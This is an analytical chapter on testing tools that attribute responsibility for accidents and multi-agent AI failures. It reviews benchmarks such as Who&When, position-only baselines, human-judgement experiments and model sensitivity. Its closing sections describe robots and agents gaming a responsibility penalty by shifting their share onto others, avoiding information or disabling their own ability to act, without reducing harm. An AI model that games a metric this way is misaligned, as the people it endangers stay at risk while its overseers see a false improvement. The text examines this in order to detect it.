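Automated attribution seems reasonable for routine disputes between firms, if a public body sets the definitions and any affected person can take the case to court. The public body should also send some routine cases to a judge even when nobody objects, and publish the results. Otherwise courts will examine only the findings that someone could afford to challenge.

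## Testing the tool before anyone relies on it

Suppose an insurer plans to settle routine claims with a tool that reasons about responsibility, and the supplier says the software is formally verified. The proof shows that the program applies its definition of responsibility correctly, but not that the definition identifies the right party or that a finding would stay the same after a small change to the model. The insurer can run three tests of its own.

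| Question | Procedure | Pass criterion | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool find the right agent where the answer is known? | Run it on cases solved by hand, then on simulated accidents with planted faults | Every hand-solved case is right, and on the others the tool clearly beats the best rule that ignores the evidence | It names whoever acted last |
| Do findings match considered human judgement? | Ask people to judge the same cases before they see the tool's answers | The tool agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another, and someone can defend each remaining disagreement | It treats a driver who obeyed the lights like one who jumped them |
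| Do findings survive reasonable changes to the model? | Agree on a list of defensible changes, then rerun the tool after each | The same party comes first every time, or the report states which change matters | The ranking depends on whether two people count as one agent |

### Cases with a known answer

A formal tool should get the right answer in cases that a person can solve by hand, including the two-vehicle crash, the icy fork in fog and the three controllers at the station. The tests should also include a bystander who could not have changed the outcome, because a program that copied the uncorrected STIT formula for causal omission would get that case wrong.

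Small cases test only the calculation. Testing whether a method can find the right agent in a long, messy log requires a large collection of failures with known causes. Researchers have built several such collections from the failures of teams of language-model agents. In these teams, copies of a language model work together on a task, each with a different job, such as searching the web or writing code.

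*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 labelled failures from 127 teams of agents. Each label identifies one agent and one decisive step. A step is decisive if correcting it, and letting everything after it go right, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the labelled step is the earliest.

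Three experts divided the logs among themselves and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain ones until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours in total. Even after these checks, the labels rest on what the experts believed a correction would have achieved.

Zhang and colleagues tried three simple ways of having a language model find the error. The model was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, scoring 53.5%, and best at naming the step when it went through the log one step at a time, scoring 14.2%. Both scores are averages over two kinds of team and over tests with and without access to the correct answer to the team's task.

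*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results since then. One model turns the log into a graph that shows which earlier output each step relied on. Another model works backwards through the graph and checks each link against the log. The table gives percentage accuracy for methods that did not see the correct answer.

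| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log at once | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, influence graph | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

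The generated teams, which an algorithm designed, have logs of at most ten steps. The hand-built team's logs have up to 130 steps, which makes the exact step much harder to find. Better language models explain part of the progress in finding it. On the generated teams, the newer model raised accuracy from 13.5% to 46.4% when reading the whole log at once, and the influence graph added another 9 points. Better prompting can achieve as much without a newer model. In Bakish and colleagues' comparison, a 2025 method called A2P scored 47.5% on the generated teams with GPT-4o. On the hand-built team it scored 29.3%, the same as the influence graph.

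Progress on naming the agent is less certain. The hand-built set has only 58 logs, so the rise from 53.4% to 63.8% amounts to six more correct answers. An earlier method, CHIEF, had a published agent score of 72.4% on this set but scored 51.7% when Bakish and colleagues ran its code with Claude Opus 5. A buyer should therefore test the combination of method and language model it will use.

Bakish and colleagues also report that their method picks a step within three of the labelled step in 84% of the generated logs. That margin is generous, because three steps either side makes a window of seven, which covers most of a ten-step log. The method could help an engineer decide where to look first, but it is far too unreliable to use as grounds for blaming anyone, since even on the generated teams it identifies the wrong agent in 29% of cases.

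### Rules that score well without reading the log

A method can score well by exploiting where the labels tend to fall. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied software agents that handle airline and retail customers. In the sets where most failures came from the agent giving up too early, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, and none of the methods they tested on those sets did better.

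The last-step rule did well because of a labelling convention. To find a decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif replayed each run and looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of the 596 failures in one collection had such a step. In the rest, the agent could still have reached the goal when it stopped, so the label marked the point where it gave up, usually at the end of the run. When they scored the rule only on failures with a confirmed decisive step, it did little better than chance.

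They propose reporting a method's lift:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position-only rule

The position-only rules always name the first, middle or last step. On Who&When's hand-built team, always naming the last step is right about 12% of the time, which beats the 8.8% that Zhang and colleagues' best method scored there without access to the correct answer. The influence graph's 29.3% is about 17 points better than the last-step rule. On the generated teams, always naming the first step scores 16%, but random choice scores 19%, so a buyer should compare a method with random choice too. Some methods have a built-in preference for certain positions. Part of the precision of *StepFinder* (2026), a small model trained to find the faulty step, comes from a bias towards early steps.

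For an accident tool, the equivalent of the last-step rule is to blame the operator, who is often the last person who could have acted. Suppose the operator is the right answer in 70 of 100 simulated accidents. A tool that scores 74 may have got all 70 right but only four of the other 30, missing most of the faults in the software, the rota or the map. The insurer should check those 30 cases separately, since a good overall score can hide a moral crumple zone.

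### Doubtful labels and planted faults

Experts who label failures independently often disagree. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts reviewed 289 logs and flagged every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the flagged steps, only 16.2% were flagged by all three experts, and 56.1% were flagged by just one. For example, one expert might expect a team of agents to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

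Many failures have several defensible explanations, according to In and colleagues, who also conclude that language models did badly on Who&When because it accepts only one. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second probably goes too far. Their experts could flag any number of steps, whereas the task in Who&When is to identify the earliest decisive one. Scores on Who&When have also risen a lot without any change to its labels, so the early results must be partly due to weak early methods.

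When testers plant a fault, experts don't have to guess where the trouble began. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, includes planted faults. The tester has to hide the answer carefully. For its evaluation, *BLADE* (2026) removed data that was left over from building the benchmark and revealed where the planted errors were. A planted fault can also have more than one acceptable explanation, as *DeFA* (2026) notes of some cases in Who&When Pro. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the dataset's single-agent runs because attribution on them is already nearly perfect, which suggests that the remaining difficulty is telling several agents apart.

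The number of runs also matters. *POIROT* (2026) tests its method on preset faults, with ten runs for each fault in one of its simulated systems. Ten runs can expose a bad method, but they are too few to show that a method is reliable, because one that is wrong a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of getting all ten right.

A tester who plants a fault to check a responsibility-reasoning tool knows where the trouble began, but not everyone who could have prevented the accident. If the tester loads a wrong map into a delivery robot, the trouble began with the map, but an operator with a working link and enough time could still have moved the robot. To find out who could have prevented the accident, the tester has to replay the simulation with different actions for each party and each group of parties, and record which changes would have prevented it whatever the others did.

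### How learned methods differ from formal ones

The methods tested on Who&When predict which label an expert would choose. They can be applied to logs from systems that nobody has modeled, but a correct prediction does not show that another action would have worked. A formal tool needs a model of the system, which it can use to find a strategy that would have prevented the failure. Its mistakes come mainly from errors in that model, whereas a learned method can fail on one log after succeeding on another that looks almost the same.

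The tool's answer and the benchmark's label may also differ because they answer different questions. In the example of the two factories on the river, each has enough pollutant to kill the fish. Under Who&When's definition, factory A made the decisive error, because the fish survive if A holds back and everything afterwards goes right. Under the strategic definition, A is not individually responsible, because B might have dumped its pollutant anyway. The benchmark would therefore count a formal tool's answer as wrong even if the tool had applied the strategic definition correctly. Naagarajan and Streif found a similar effect with one language model, whose accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85% once they told it that runs abandoned too early were labelled at the point of giving up.

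A supplier could have a language model draft the formal model from the logs. The insurer should then test the draft separately from the calculation. Otherwise, the insurer could not tell whether a wrong finding came from an action missing from the draft or from a fault in the program that does the calculation.

### Comparing findings with people's judgements

Psychologists have tested some of the formulas for degrees of responsibility against people's ratings. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the Blame*, had participants play a game with three computer players in which everyone counted triangles in complicated diagrams. Each group of participants had a different rule for turning the answers into a team result. After each round, participants rated how responsible each player was. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility matched the ratings well.

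In *Finding Fault* (2012), Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado report that people's ratings also depended on how many different ways a player could have become decisive. This supports Baier and colleagues' objection to rules based only on the smallest group in which an agent makes the difference. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (2013), Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan add that people consider how important a player seemed to the team's success before anyone acted. A tool that works only backwards from the outcome would miss this earlier importance, though a forward-looking finding could supply it.

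These experiments used low-stakes games, so the insurer should run its own with accidents like those it handles. Participants need the same facts as the tool and should answer before they see its output. They should answer separate questions about who could have prevented the accident, who knew enough to do so, who broke a rule and who deserves blame, because a single question about who was "responsible" would mix these together. They should then see pairs of cases that differ in one respect and have a chance to revise their answers, because a considered judgement is one that people keep after such a comparison.

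The pass criterion has to allow for disagreement among the participants. If two randomly chosen participants rank the parties the same way in 70% of cases, a tool that agrees with a random participant in 68% of cases does about as well as a person would. A 95% threshold would require the tool to agree with participants more often than they agree with each other.

### When a human and a machine both err

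Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

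A tool based on strategic ability would not make this distinction. If either driver could have prevented the death, each gets a Shapley share of 1/2, whether human or machine. The Florida jury put most of the fault on the driver and less on Tesla, which is closer to the participants' split, although one verdict can have many explanations.

It is unclear whether this disagreement counts against the tool. Awad and colleagues treat the reduced blame as a warning that the public may react too little to faults in automated cars, in which case the intuition is wrong. But participants may think that a machine cannot deserve blame, which is also Porter and colleagues' view. A follow-up could add the manufacturer to the parties participants can blame. If the missing blame went to the manufacturer, the tool would have been right about how much responsibility lay on the machine's side, and its only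 error would be assigning that responsibility to the machine itself. If the blame disappeared, there would be more reason to suspect that participants were biased.

Other disagreements are easier to settle. When blue jumps the lights and hits red, people who blame only blue can point to the broken rule, and would probably do so even after hearing that red could have stopped. The tool should add the rule to its report. But the tool should not change when the majority is mistaken about what someone was able to do, for example if they believe an operator could have stopped a robot that a stop command could not reach in time. In the canteen case, philosophers disagree, so neither answer should count as an error.

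### Small changes to the model

A sensitivity report helps a person contest one finding. Before buying the tool, the insurer can run the same kind of check on many cases to learn how often the ranking changes. In Baier and colleagues' station example, the first controller can keep the train off the closed platform by itself, while the other two can do so only together. The table gives the Shapley shares after three changes to this model.

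| Model | First controller | Second controller | Third controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| The third controller also has a signal that stops any train before the closed platform | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The second and third count as one agent | 1/2 | 1/2 jointly | 1/2 jointly |
| The first and second count as one agent | 1 jointly | 1 jointly | 0 |

Giving the third controller one extra action raises its responsibility from 1/6 to 1/2. It also reduces the second controller's responsibility to zero, because the third no longer needs its help. After the second and third controllers are merged, the first no longer has the largest share. Merging the first and second reduces the third's responsibility to zero, even though its switches and options have not changed.

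The finding that the first controller alone could have kept the train away from the closed platform is much more stable, because it holds in every model that lists that controller separately. The tool therefore passes the test on this finding but fails it on the claim that the first controller is the most responsible. An insurer could rely on the first finding and treat the shares of responsibility as a starting point for negotiation.

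A tester who may change anything can overturn any finding, so each change on the list needs a reason that someone familiar with the case would accept. For example, the tester could add a signal that the station has and the modeller may have overlooked, or merge two controllers who share a desk and a supervisor. The tester should write the list before seeing any results and try the changes both singly and in pairs. Ten compatible changes require 55 reruns, ten with a single change and 45 with a pair.

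Sometimes a formula makes the reruns unnecessary. At the icy junction, where neither vehicle brakes, A1's share minus A2's equals f₂ − f₁, where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that A1's and A2's brakes fail. The ranking therefore depends only on which vehicle had the more reliable brakes. If the estimates of f₁ and f₂ overlap, the tool should report that it cannot rank the vehicles.

### Agents that weigh their own responsibility

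Tests become more important when the findings influence what machines do. Mu and Najib give each agent i a utility that subtracts a penalty for responsibility from its expected reward:

uᵢ = expected reward − λ × degree of responsibility

The coefficient λ sets how much an agent gives up to avoid responsibility. Each agent's best choice depends on what the others do, so Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its strategy alone.

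Adding a responsibility term to agents' costs is meant to make the agents more careful. Suppose two delivery vehicles meet at an intersection. A vehicle that stops pays a late fee of 3, and one that crosses alone pays nothing. If both go, they crash and each pays an insurance excess of 2. Without a responsibility term, both go, because going is cheaper than stopping whatever the other vehicle does. Each vehicle has a Shapley share of 1/2 for the crash, so the responsibility term adds λ/2 to its cost of crashing. With λ = 4, a crash costs each vehicle 2 + 2 = 4, so stopping is now better if the other vehicle goes. In two of the equilibria, one vehicle crosses and the other waits.

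In a third equilibrium, each vehicle goes with probability 0.75. The expected cost of going is 0.75 × 4 = 3, the same as stopping, so neither vehicle gains by changing. They still crash in 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of encounters. Raising λ to 56 lowers the probability of going to 0.1 and the crash rate to 1%. An agreed rule about who goes first would remove the crashes with a much smaller penalty. The designer therefore has to check which equilibrium the vehicles reach, because a responsibility term does not by itself make them safe.

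### Lowering the share without lowering the harm

An agent that is penalised for its measured share of responsibility may find a way to lower that share without reducing the danger. Suppose two delivery robots meet on a narrow pavement. Each moves to the wall side or the kerb side without knowing which the other will choose, and they collide if they pick the same side. At first both choose at random, so they collide half the time. Under Mu and Najib's formula, each robot's share is 1/4.

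Now the first robot always picks the wall side, while the second keeps choosing at random. They still collide half the time, but the first robot's share falls to 0 and the second's rises to 1/2. The formula depends on what the second robot could have achieved given the first one's strategy, and it could have avoided every collision by picking the kerb. That result would be fair if the second robot could learn the first one's habit. Otherwise, the first robot has shifted its share to the second without making collisions any less likely.

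The example also shows an error in the method for finding equilibria. Mu and Najib's proof assumes that an agent's share is a linear function of the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. The share is not linear here, because the first robot's share is 0 if it always picks the wall, 0 if it always picks the kerb, and 1/4 if it mixes the two equally. If both sides bring the same reward, two robots choosing at random would satisfy Mu and Najib's equations for an equilibrium, although either could raise its utility by always picking one side. Software that uses this method should check each proposed equilibrium against the original utility formula.

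Agents could lower their measured responsibility in other ways. If the penalty depends on blameworthiness, a robot may learn not to check a camera that would reveal a pedestrian. If it depends on ability, a robot may put itself in situations where it can no longer stop, just as a vehicle with useless brakes has a 0 share of responsibility for a crash that is certain to happen. The designer can reduce both problems by modeling earlier choices, such as checking the camera or slowing down, as actions.

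Another remedy is to penalise each robot for the full probability of a collision instead of its share. On the narrow pavement, the first robot would then gain nothing by always picking the wall side while the second chose at random. This would be unfair as a finding about responsibility, because it penalises a robot for collisions it could not have prevented. But a training signal does not have to be fair in that sense, because its purpose is to change behaviour and nobody has to treat the penalty as blame.

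To test for this problem, the company can run the same simulated encounters with λ at 0 and at its planned value, and count injuries, collisions and near misses without using the responsibility formula. The system fails if the responsibility shares fall but the harm does not. The count should also include harms that the penalty doesn't cover, because a robot penalized only for collisions may learn to stand still and block the pavement.
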